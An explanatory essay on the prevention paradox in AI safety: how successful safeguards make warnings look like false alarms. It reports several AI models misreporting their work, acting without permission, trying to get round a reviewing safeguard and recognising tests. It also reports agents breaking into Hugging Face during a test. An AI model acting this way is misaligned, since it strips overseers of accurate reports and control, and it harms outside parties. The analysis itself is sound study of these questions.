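# The prevention paradox: when successful AI risk mitigation looks like a false alarm

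## How a heeded warning can look like a false alarm

The prevention paradox arises when people act on a warning and prevent the harm, which makes the danger look as though it had never been serious. *The paradox of prevention*, a piece on public health, describes prevention as something that "succeeds when nothing happens". It illustrates this with an imaginary television hospital series about prevention instead of surgery, in which viewers tune in the next week to learn whether Betty's blood pressure is still down.

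The pattern matters for AI safety because so much of the field's public work consists of warnings. AI safety experts warn that AI systems could help people build weapons or attack computer networks, deceive and manipulate, or pursue aims their developers never intended. The MIT AI Risk Repository groups these under capabilities that could cause "mass harm", wording that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) reproduces. A safeguard is any step that makes such harm less likely. A developer may withhold a model from release or add filters that block dangerous requests, software companies may patch security holes that a model could exploit, and a legislature may pass rules. If the safeguard works, the harm doesn't occur, which is also what people would see if the experts had been wrong.

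### From the warning to the verdict

In the early months of COVID-19, sceptics treated a heeded warning as a false alarm. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published a model of the epidemic in Britain. It projected that if the virus spread unchecked, half a million people would die and demand for intensive-care beds would reach thirty times the supply. Even under the best version of the government's milder plan, it projected about 250,000 deaths. Within days, the government abandoned that plan and moved towards lockdown. Neil Ferguson, the report's lead author, then lowered his projection of the death toll, and sceptics announced that he had admitted to being wrong. He replied that the projection had fallen because of the lockdown, and that his figure for an uncontrolled epidemic had not changed.

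The philosopher Maarten Boudry told this story in April 2020 in The Conversation's *A strange paradox*, and he argued that the sceptics had made the wrong comparison. They compared the actual death toll with the forecast. Judging the lockdown requires comparing the actual toll with the number of people who would have died without it. That number is a counterfactual, because it describes what would have happened if everyone had ignored the warning.

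Boudry also allowed that the Imperial predictions might have been wrong because of a faulty assumption or a modelling error. He mentions this only in passing, but it deserves more weight. The half-million figure was a model's estimate, not an observed toll, so Ferguson added no new evidence by standing by it. COVID-19 is also an untidy case because a great many people did die, and the dispute was over the gap between the forecast and the toll. The clearest cases end in a non-event, meaning that the harm does not occur at all, whatever the reason.

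The paradox arises only when the action taken in response to a warning prevented harm. If the harm would not have happened even without that action, the warning was a false alarm in the strict sense, and sceptics are right to call it one. Showing that a safeguard prevented harm therefore always requires evidence beyond the fact that the harm did not happen.

### Other ideas with similar names

Epidemiologists use "prevention paradox" for something else. The term goes back to Geoffrey Rose, who first formally stated the idea in *Strategy of prevention* (Rose, 1981), based on work on heart disease. If 10,000 people each run a 1% risk of a disease and 500 people each run a 10% risk, the first group produces about 100 cases and the second about 50, so most of the patients come from the low-risk group. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* gives the example of alcohol, where moderate drinkers account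 for more of the total disease burden than heavy drinkers because there are so many more of them. A measure can therefore do a population a great deal of good while offering each member very little, as *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* explains.

The two senses are related because prevention earns little gratitude in both, though for different reasons. In Rose's sense, the benefit can be counted but is small for each person. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* points out that public support may therefore be weak for a measure that asks many people to change their habits to spare a few. In the sense that concerns AI, the benefit consists of events that never happened, which nobody can count directly. Writers conflate the two senses. *COVID-19 – An Opportunity to Redesign Health Policy Thinking*, for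 example, attaches Rose's name to the complaint that people undervalue lockdowns because the benefits are hidden.

"Preparedness paradox" is a much closer synonym, and the term that writers on disaster planning prefer. *Trust is gone AI safety needs individuals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies it to AI and treats it as "almost always a communication issue", in which the public never learns how little the authorities knew beforehand or how much work went into avoiding the disaster. That may well explain some of the scorn, but it assumes the disaster was coming. Better publicity would show people how hard the engineers worked, but a sceptic could believe all of it and still think the work was pointless.

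A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that causes people to act so that it does not come true. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, called it the "suicidal prophecy" and left it in a footnote, because his subject was the opposite case, in which a rumour of insolvency ruins a solvent bank. Merton remarked that someone who makes a self-fulfilling prophecy will cite the course of events as proof that he was right from the start, even though his prediction was false when he made it. A heeded warning can have the opposite problem, because preventing the harm can make a sound warning look mistaken.

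The idea has an exact form, which Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, set out. Let F be a forecast, stated as a probability distribution over some outcome Y. The forecast is correct if

F = P(Y | do(F)),

where the right-hand side is the distribution of Y that results once the forecaster has issued F. A self-defeating prophecy is a forecast for which the two sides differ. In their example, policy-makers order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many COVID-19 cases exceeds one half; distancing always keeps cases low, and without it they always climb. Forecast 90%, and distancing follows and cases stay low. Forecast 20%, and nobody distances and cases climb. Every number from 0 to 100% turns out wrong, a predicament that goes by the name of the prophet's dilemma.

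The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that this kind of feedback invalidated economic forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts his argument and the 1954 replies by Grunberg and Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon, who argued that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that is still accurate after people respond to it. This works when people respond gradually. Suppose that the true chance of harm falls steadily as the announced chance rises, from 90% when the forecast is 0% to 10% when the forecast is 100%. Then a forecast of 50% is correct. The distancing example has no such forecast because the response changes abruptly at a threshold.

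Boeken and colleagues' solution is a conditional forecast that predicts many cases without distancing and few with it. Both predictions can be correct together. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, recommends the same "if no action is taken" phrasing, because a forecaster whose predictions keep failing soon loses people's trust. This is good advice, but the warning can still go untested. Boeken and colleagues distinguish "observational" correctness, which concerns the course that people might actually take after hearing the forecast, from "counterfactual" correctness, which concerns the courses they will not take. Once the government has ordered distancing, only the prediction of few cases can be checked against data.

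### Four explanations of a non-event

Suppose that experts warn of a harm, people act, and the harm does not occur. One explanation is that the danger was real and the action prevented it. Defenders of the ozone treaty give this explanation, as do defenders of the Y2K repairs, which were meant to stop computers from misreading the year 2000. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, calls Y2K a challenge successfully met and regrets that people now look back on it with a shrug or a laugh.

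Another possibility is that there was no danger. The experts may have reasoned carefully from what they knew and still been wrong, in which case the safeguards used resources without preventing any harm.

Harm can also be avoided by luck, when the danger was real and the safeguards did little. *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety* (Cuthbertson, 2025) opens with the night of 26 September 1983, when a computer error at a Soviet warning station brought the world close to nuclear war. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alert to be false. This was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and it is hard to classify. People who think a different officer would have passed the alert up the chain will call it luck, while those who think a human being was at that desk precisely to catch such errors will say a safeguard worked.

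Lastly, the harm may not have happened yet. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies. According to the essay, opponents of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, reasoned the same way when they pointed out that people had already worried about smaller models and that those models had proved safe.

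The essay acknowledges that the argument from delay holds only where the risk rises as something else rises, such as the dose of a drug or the capability of an AI system. It doesn't excuse a pundit who announces before every election that the winners will abolish elections, since nothing makes that outcome more likely each time. The argument therefore depends on whether AI is like the drug. The essay's reason for thinking so is that it would be surprising if AI systems never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists, even by the year 2500. That is plausible, but it supports only the claim that a threshold exists somewhere, not an expert's prediction about a particular model or year.

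More than one of these explanations can be true. A danger may have been real but smaller than the experts feared, and the safeguards may have dealt with half of it.

Each of the explanations predicts the non-event, so even a clever, unbiased observer cannot use it to choose among them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same mistake in a machine-learning model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. Doctors give extra care to the patients with high scores, the care works, and those patients stay at home. The new records accurately show such patients doing well, but they contain no case of what happens without the extra care. When engineers retrain the model on these records, it comes to underestimate the risk for future patients who may get no extra care.

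Adrian Kent made a related point about physics in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Before a new particle collider opened, other physicists had argued from the absence of certain past disasters that the chance of it causing a catastrophe over ten years was below 2 in 100 million. Kent cautioned that this kind of argument gives an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. The true risk might be zero or just under the bound, and even the bound depends on theoretical assumptions. A heeded warning raises a further problem, because years without a disaster put a bound only on the risk with safeguards in place, while the dispute is about the risk without them.

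Even when something does go wrong, people can disagree about what it shows. A comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the essayist Gwern on the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Gwern objects that calling an event a "warning shot", a small AI accident that people hope will alert everyone, is already a conclusion about it. Someone else will call the same event a minor bug that is easily patched.

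### How far a non-event should move belief

A non-event that fits every explanation is still evidence, because it fits some of them better than others. A person should shift belief towards whichever hypothesis made the observed outcome more likely, and Bayes' rule gives the size of that shift based on how much more likely the hypothesis made the outcome.

In an example with invented figures, someone thinks a danger is 50% likely to be real. If it is real and nobody acts, harm follows 90% of the time, and if it is not real, harm never follows. People then act, and their mitigation removes a share e of the chance of harm, where e = 0 means it has no effect and e = 1 means it prevents all harm.

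Suppose the danger is real in 1,000 of 2,000 possible worlds. Without mitigation, 900 of those 1,000 would suffer the harm and 100 would escape by luck. Strong mitigation, with e = 0.95, prevents the harm in 855 of the 900, leaving 45 that still suffer it. A person who sees no harm knows only that their world is one of 1,955: the 855 where mitigation worked, the 100 that escaped by luck, and the 1,000 where there was never any danger. The danger was real in 955 of these, so the probability that it was real in their world falls only from 50% to about 49%.

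| Share of the harm that mitigation removes (e) | Quiet worlds: mitigation prevented the harm | Quiet worlds: luck | Quiet worlds: no danger | Belief that the danger was real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 855 | 100 | 1,000 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 450 | 100 | 1,000 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 100 | 1,000 | 16% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |

With weak mitigation (e = 0.1), belief in the danger should drop to 16%. Ignoring mitigation, as people do in the prevention paradox, effectively sets e to zero and lowers that belief to 9%. That figure is much too low if the mitigation was strong, but close to correct if it was weak, in which case 49% is too high.

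So two people can agree about the prior and the non-event, reason correctly, and still arrive at 49% and 16%. Their dispute is mostly about e. They could make progress by asking what the safeguard did, to whom it applied, and what happened in places that lacked it. For example, a filter on one company's model removes little of the danger if an equally capable model without filters is easily available.

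The table also shows that the better the mitigation, the weaker the evidence a non-event provides about the danger. As e approaches 1, a non-event becomes as likely with a real danger as without one, so belief stays close to where it began. However good the mitigation, belief never rises above the 50% it started from, so at best a non-event doesn't count against a warning. An expert who cites a non-event as proof that the warning was right makes the mistake of Merton's prophet. When mitigation is strong, a non-event barely changes any prior, so someone who began at 10% will still be near 10% afterwards. This is one reason critics complain that the paradox makes warnings unfalsifiable.

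The 90% figure assumes that a real danger would almost certainly have shown itself by now, but it may take longer to appear. If the chance of harm so far was only 10% even with no safeguards, a non-event lowers belief in the danger from 50% to about 47%, and e hardly matters. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives a similar calculation. It starts with even odds between a theory that each step carries a 2% chance of disaster and a theory that each step carries none, and three steps without disaster lower the first theory's probability only to 48.5%. If the first theory had put the chance at 90% per step, and nobody had taken precautions, the same three steps would lower its probability to about one in a thousand. Experts who gave low odds or no date should therefore lose little credibility when nothing happens, while those who were nearly sure, and whom nobody heeded, should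 lose almost all of it.

For most AI safeguards, nobody has a good figure for e, partly because developers facing severe harms have to act on limited evidence rather than wait for conclusive evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Once the precautions are in place, developers can no longer run the simplest test of whether they were necessary, which is to do nothing and watch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that preventing a dangerous action, interrupting a disaster under way and recovering afterwards each require separate evidence of effectiveness, so a single e for "AI safety" would mean very little.

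Developers produce safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches one for a model whose safeguards keep the added risk of large-scale misuse below a chosen threshold. This is the right thing to show before a release, but on its own it covers only the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. That risk can be low because the safeguards are strong or because the model was never dangerous. Telling these apart also requires measuring what the same model can do without its safeguards.

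## The case that AI safety experts cannot escape the problem

The most pessimistic view of the prevention paradox is that AI safety experts cannot escape it by keeping better records or explaining themselves more clearly, because the way companies build and release AI models hides what a safeguard prevented. OpenAI provided a good example in September 2026 when it shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

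### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company would not release the model, and quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on why. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model completed complex tasks better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and was less prone to stopping before a job was finished, which OpenAI calls "model laziness".

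Internal tests also found two faults, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Jain called this a trade-off, since OpenAI wants a model that respects its limits but keeps working when a task gets hard.

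The public did not get the model and saw little of the evidence against it. Jain told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* points out that the Journal's report did not name them. Without knowing which tests these were, readers can't tell whether the model misreported its work once in ten tasks or once in ten thousand.

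Even full test results would not have shown what would have happened if OpenAI had released the model. That depends on how many people would have given it access to their email, servers or bank accounts, how often it would have overstepped, and how often users or other safeguards would have caught it. OpenAI can estimate some of this from tests, but it never observed any of it. Nothing the company disclosed suggests that it averted a catastrophe, and a sceptic could reasonably say that it held back a defective product, as manufacturers often do.

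Later releases have made the decision harder to judge. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported that by late October OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model from the same generation, to its paying users. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Because OpenAI was selling a model closely related to the shelved one within a month and a successor within two, a casual observer might conclude that the danger had been imaginary.

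That conclusion doesn't follow, because the released models may behave differently from the one OpenAI shelved. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.1 Terra is more reliable than the previous Terra model at staying within its assigned scope and admitting obstacles, the areas where GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. The company had also changed how it trains its models. In September it paused training of its most capable systems over an incident it treats as separate, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it resumed only after cutting off those systems' internet access.

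It is also unclear whether OpenAI fixed the faults. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is about level with GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. This omission sounds much like the reporting fault in the shelved model. OpenAI may have reduced the fault to a tolerable level or accepted more of it. The comparison doesn't show which, because it is with the model already on sale in September, not the shelved one.

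### Why the public cannot check

The first difficulty is that companies apply most safeguards before the public sees a model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, from Futurum Group, warns corporate customers that the models they can buy are, "by design, a step behind what the labs know their models can do". The same gap affects anyone trying to judge a warning. By the time people use a model, its developer has trained it to refuse some requests and set up monitoring to catch others. They therefore see only the protected version, just as the hospital records described patients who had already received extra care.

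Even the developer cannot clearly tell how safe a model is. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading over time. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, good results may not show how it would behave in use.

A withheld model also leaves no record of the harm it would have done. When one country refuses to approve a drug, its doctors can look at what happened in countries that approved it. No country has GPT-6.1 Astra, so there are no injured users, no court cases and no comparison group, and the same would be true if the withheld model were harmless.

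AI warnings also rarely come with a date on which people can settle the matter. The Y2K warnings concerned 1 January 2000, and by the following week everyone could at least agree on what had happened. *AI Safety*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), describes AI development as a continuing process with rising risks, and contrasts this with the fear that a dangerous system will emerge suddenly. If this is right, a sceptic can declare a false alarm in any quiet year, and an expert can reply that the harm is still to come. An expert could fix this by attaching a date and a probability to the warning, but would then be wrong in public if the timing was off.

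Each new model also reopens the argument sceptics and experts had over the Californian bill SB 1047, about whether the last model's clean record applies to the next. In August OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI then released that model, shelved the next Astra and released the one after it, all within about three months. Unchanged test scores don't settle the argument either. thezvi reads the similar scores of GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra as a sign of losing ground, because in thezvi's view the challenge grows with each generation.

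The remaining difficulty concerns only the worst outcomes. A vaccine trial leaves some volunteers unvaccinated so that researchers can count how many fall ill. If a model might help someone start a pandemic, nobody could justify releasing it without safeguards in one country as a comparison. The experiment wouldn't work anyway, because a pandemic that began there would spread to the protected countries. Developers can still run smaller tests, such as measuring what a model can do with its safeguards removed, but these don't show how many deaths the safeguards prevent.

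### Why neglect can look like good judgement

The problem is worse if the harm is human extinction, because nobody would be left to see the comparison. The blogger gracekind (2025), in *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, imagines two civilisations threatened by asteroids. Civilisation A watches the sky and deflects any asteroid that approaches, while Civilisation B spends nothing on defence. B's people consider their policy a success as long as no asteroid hits, and if one does, they are no longer alive to change their minds. Every surviving civilisation that neglects the danger has therefore never seen the disaster happen.

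This resembles the "anthropic shadow", the idea that observers may underestimate how common a catastrophe is because its victims cannot report it. gracekind applies this idea to spending and concludes that people should be highly sceptical of neglecting existential risks, because neglect looks more successful to survivors than it is.

Neglecting a danger makes it look smaller to the survivors, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 2,000 civilisations all neglect a possible danger. For 1,000 of them the danger is real and brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, and for the other 1,000 there is no danger. After a century, about 366 of the endangered civilisations remain, along with all 1,000 of the safe ones. Only 27% of the survivors face a real danger, compared with 50% of the original civilisations. If every civilisation had instead taken precautions that worked perfectly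 and left no trace, all 2,000 would have survived and the figure would still be 50%.

But 27% is also the correct answer for a survivor who knows nothing else. Survivors go wrong only when they conclude that neglect was a good policy, because the policy destroyed 634 of the 2,000 civilisations and none of those is available for comment. It isn't a safe policy for the future either, since another century of it would destroy about 17% of the survivors. (Someone who thinks that survival carries no information, because nobody could have observed anything else, would stay at 50% and give neglect no credit at all.)

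The argument has two limits. First, it offers no evidence that any particular danger is real, so someone who invents an extinction risk can use it as easily as someone who has discovered a real one. Second, it covers only harms that leave no witnesses. Asteroids come in many sizes, so Civilisation B would see small impacts and near misses long before the fatal one, if it looked. Civilisation A has even better evidence, because it can list the asteroids it deflected, so its astronomers barely face the prevention paradox. AI safety experts have no such list, and how closely AI resembles the asteroid case depends on whether smaller versions of large AI disasters come first.

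### The climb to Armageddon

Cappelen and colleagues grant that AI threatens human existence but argue that, under certain conditions, safety measures make the threat worse. They therefore question what the pessimist has assumed so far, that preventing harm is good and the only difficulty is proving that it was prevented.

Their model is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a probable death. The argument about AI has the same shape:

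1. A safety failure will occur, where a failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we expect AI to have reached at its first failure.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

The argument implies that we shouldn't provide AI safety. If it is sound, an expert could prove that a safeguard prevented a disaster this year and still deserve no credit, because the safeguard may have replaced it with a larger one later.

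The conclusion does follow from the premises, so the question is which of them to give up. The certainty of failure does a great deal of the work. Suppose that without safety measures AI fails early and does damage D₁. With them, there is a chance q that it never fails, and otherwise it fails late and does the larger damage D₂. If nothing else matters, the measures are worth having when

(1 − q) × D₂ < D₁, or equivalently q > 1 − D₁/D₂.

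If the late failure is twice as bad as the early one, safety needs a more than 50% chance of working permanently. If it is ten times as bad, the chance must exceed 90%, and if it is a hundred times as bad, 99%. This is why Cappelen and colleagues argue that ordinary optimism isn't enough. They think the potential damage may grow without limit, in which case safety has to become almost perfect.

They give three reasons to doubt that it can. Every safety measure depends somewhere on fallible people or devices, such as a regulator, a programmer or a switch that cuts the power. Precision gets harder as the target shrinks, as it does for a darts player aiming at the innermost part of the bullseye, whereas causing damage takes no precision. And if people use AI itself to keep safety in balance with danger, the balance will fluctuate, and one bad stretch is enough to cause a disaster. These are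 good reasons to expect failures, but weaker reasons to expect a failure that kills 10,000 people with certainty, and the formula's result depends heavily on that difference.

Damage may not keep growing, either. Once a climber is high enough for a fall to be fatal, climbing higher doesn't make the fall any worse. Cappelen and colleagues admit in a footnote that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only up to the height at which a fall might be fatal. They doubt that damage from AI has a maximum, since a hostile system could do worse than kill everyone. But if an early failure would already be about as bad as a late one, D₁/D₂ is close to 1 and even a modest chance of lasting success justifies the safeguard.

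Another reply is that minimising the first failure is the wrong goal. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If nobody can save the town or the city, saving the village makes the first successful attack bigger, but it is still obviously right. They accept this. They answer that nobody knows whether later AI disasters are unavoidable, that a small early one might lead people to prevent the rest, and that a good safety record might attract investment and bring the final disaster sooner. The last point, in which the prevention paradox itself causes harm, is plausible, but they support it with a scenario rather than data and concede that the overall balance in such cases is complicated.

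They also don't object to sterile surgical instruments or checklists for aircraft maintenance, which don't obviously make the next failure worse. They accept that some measures, like handles fixed to the rock face, both prevent a fall and soften it, and that climbing with handles could be a great idea. So their argument is against safeguards that work like chalk, by letting developers go on to more powerful systems while leaving the eventual failure as likely and as severe as before.

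It is hard to say whether shelving GPT-6.1 Astra passes this test. Refusing to release a model looks like keeping the climber on the ground. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that OpenAI hoped to reuse the shelved model's base for later ones, and OpenAI was selling a more capable Astra seven weeks later, so the decision looks more like giving the climber chalk. A policy that stopped the climb altogether would pass more easily, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view.

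Their first premise also has no date, so although the argument might be right, no non-event could ever count against it.

### Harms that people can count

The pessimistic case applies much better to rare, extreme harms than to the trouble AI systems cause in ordinary use. Both of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults are ordinary ones. A model that exceeds its instructions will do so many times over many tasks, and engineers can count how often. OpenAI did this for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, by simulating its use on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Futurum Group reports that the model set off about half as many serious warnings of misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its rate of attempts to get round a safeguard that reviews its actions was zero, compared with 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Warnings don't measure injuries, and OpenAI was testing its own model, but this is a measured fall in a specific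 kind of misconduct. OpenAI could publish the same figures for GPT-6.1 Astra without releasing the model, so much of the secrecy is a choice that a company or a legislature could change.

A model kept from the public can still leave a record. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while running a cybersecurity test. Digital Trends adds that the Australian government and the United Nations later found that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive methods on their websites. All of these organisations were outside OpenAI and could describe what happened themselves.

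The break-in also accidentally provided part of the comparison that the pessimist thinks impossible. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time of the break-in and concluded that they would have prevented it. The harm without those safeguards is on record, so the only dispute is over whether they would have stopped it. OpenAI has an interest in the answer, so its claim needs checking by an outsider, who could do so with access to the same tests.

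Vaccination and aviation safety show that a field can keep the public's trust despite the paradox. Most people still get their children vaccinated and board aircraft without much thought. Vaccines are tested in trials, and measles returns to places where too few people are vaccinated. Investigators publish the causes of plane crashes, and pilots report near misses that passengers never noticed. Both fields are still vulnerable to the paradox. Parents who have never seen measles, for example, can find it easier to doubt the vaccine. But both fields began with deaths that everyone could see, and both still get regular evidence of what happens when protection fails.

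AI safety researchers have begun to collect records of small incidents in which agents overstep their limits. These records are direct evidence about the disasters that experts fear if those disasters would be larger versions of the same behaviour, much as small asteroids are evidence about large ones. But a count of disobedient coding agents reveals very little about a disaster that would happen another way, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon. An expert who warns of that harm has no similar record of incidents to cite.

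## The case that the warnings were simply wrong

Sceptics argue that AI safety experts can point to so few disasters simply because the experts are mistaken. They see the prevention paradox as an excuse that anyone whose predictions failed could use. They cite the long record of failed predictions of technological doom, the record of predictions about AI, and what AI companies gain by describing their products as dangerous. These arguments need separate answers, because any of them could fail without weakening the others.

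### A century of failed apocalypses

The political scientist John Mueller's *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) starts its record of mistaken warnings after the First World War, when the British prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. That war killed tens of millions of people, but European civilisation survived, and armies hardly used the chemical weapons that had inspired the fear. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was heading for a nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. The Cold War then ended with almost no fighting. According to Mueller, the alarmists moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and now to AI.

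Morgenthau's forecast is a clear failure, partly because he said nothing could prevent the war, so nobody can defend him with the usual argument that someone prevented it.

Mueller's argument is weaker when he explains why the war never came. He says the international system turned out to be stable, but he also endorses a New York Times editorial's view that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint prevented the war, the danger was real and the warnings may have helped people decide to act. The warnings were false alarms only if stability explains the outcome. Y2K, the sceptics' favourite comparison, raises the same difficulty, because so much repair work preceded the quiet outcome.

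Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* adds pollution, resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming to the list, and remarks that the demand for apocalypses seems much greater than the supply. It also cautions that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning, apart from the trend.

People often make a stronger version of this argument. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) holds that dire predictions have accompanied every supposedly dangerous advance, and the venture capitalist Sarah Guo told a conference that people once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. Palladium looked for such fears and found none during the Industrial Revolution or after the 1860s, when trains and electric light entered ordinary people's lives. The closest it found was a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who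 writes about AI safety, also searched and found Victorian doctors who thought railway travel could drive people mad, and New Yorkers who wanted overhead wires buried after a lineman died on them in public view. Both groups feared harm to individuals, not extinction, and the New Yorkers' concern was reasonable.

So the real list is shorter than sceptics suggest, and a short list can't make the next apocalypse very improbable. Suppose someone has no idea how often such predictions come true, and treats AI as one more case of the same kind. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, puts the chance that the next prediction comes true at

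(s + 1) / (n + 2),

where n is the number of earlier predictions and s the number that came true. Palladium's list has about four earlier apocalypses, none of which has happened, so the formula gives 1/6, or 17%. That is higher than the 10% chance of extinction that Mueller mocks. With fifty failures it would be 2%. Sceptics can reasonably say that they would start from a much lower figure, but then their confidence comes from the starting point and not from the record. Two of the items on the list, nuclear war and global warming, also haven't finished.

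Hastings-Woodhouse thinks AI differs from earlier scares because so many of the people worried about it are experts. When a man sued in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider from creating a black hole, physicists reassured the public, and she could find no similar consensus that AI is safe. This distinguishes AI from the collider, but not from Morgenthau's warning, since he was also an expert.

### Predictions about AI itself

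David Sacks, an investor then advising the White House on AI, made a narrower claim in August 2025. "The Doomer narratives were wrong", he wrote in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces. He said the doomers had expected the leading model to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the top models scored about the same on benchmarks, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths.

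This is a better argument than one from past predictions of apocalypse, because Sacks picked something observable and checked it. Anyone who had predicted that one company would pull far ahead of the others by mid-2025 was wrong. The prevention paradox doesn't help Sacks's opponents here, since it would be hard to credit any safeguard with keeping the leading companies level.

However, Sacks didn't name anyone who had predicted it by then. Someone who expects a take-off to begin once AI can do most AI research has no particular reason to expect a wide gap between companies before that point, and Sacks allowed that the situation could change. His evidence also concerns only one kind of danger. Competition among five companies makes it less likely that one of them will end up controlling everything, but if their models can help someone build a weapon, it also gives that person more models to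 try.

Part of Sacks's post has aged badly. He wrote that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives and that people had to prompt them heavily. Less than a year later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Sceptics' forecasts can be checked too. A writer at the magazine The Argument reviewed people's predictions for 2025 and found that those based on dislike of AI, or enthusiasm for it, had done badly.

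Hastings-Woodhouse looked for the failed predictions that sceptics have in mind, starting with five public accusations that AI safety advocates had cried wolf. None of the five cited a prediction. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, which sceptics often hold against the field, gave no date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years, a period that ends in 2043.

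Hastings-Woodhouse then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had proved false. Several people offered OpenAI's delayed release of its early language model GPT-2, as others now cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but no reply met her standard. The replies also turned up a 2023 report by The Future Society, a non-profit, which classed models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ computing operations as capable of threatening human existence if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above the lower limit. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this a badly chosen threshold for regulation, not a failed prediction. Someone also told her that StopAI, a protest group, had once claimed that every model above 10²³ operations risked causing extinction, and later removed the claim from its website. She couldn't confirm this, but considered it the clearest example of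 crying wolf.

Her search has limits, most of which she admits. Nobody can prove that no such prediction exists, fewer than 10,000 people saw her post, and her followers mostly share her concerns. She also set a high bar by excluding policy proposals. A call to regulate a model is not a forecast that the model will cause a disaster, but people who hear it will infer that the model is dangerous, and they may remember the call when nothing happens.

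A search that finds no disproved predictions can also help the sceptics' case. There may be few to find because AI safety experts rarely make predictions that events could disprove.

### Could anything count against a warning?

The logical objection to the prevention paradox is that it lets an expert who warns of a harm claim to be right whatever happens. If the harm occurs, the warning was correct. If it doesn't, the expert replies that people heeded the warning and prevented it. A warning that no outcome could count against gives people no reason to expect one outcome over another.

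Probability theory rules out this way of reasoning. Let D be the claim that the danger is real and H the event that harm occurs. Then

P(D) = P(H) × P(D | H) + P(not H) × P(D | not H).

A person's present belief has to equal the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So an expert who would have treated a disaster as confirming the danger has to treat its absence as evidence against the danger. Strong mitigation can make that evidence very weak, as in the earlier example, but it can't make the absence of harm count as confirmation.

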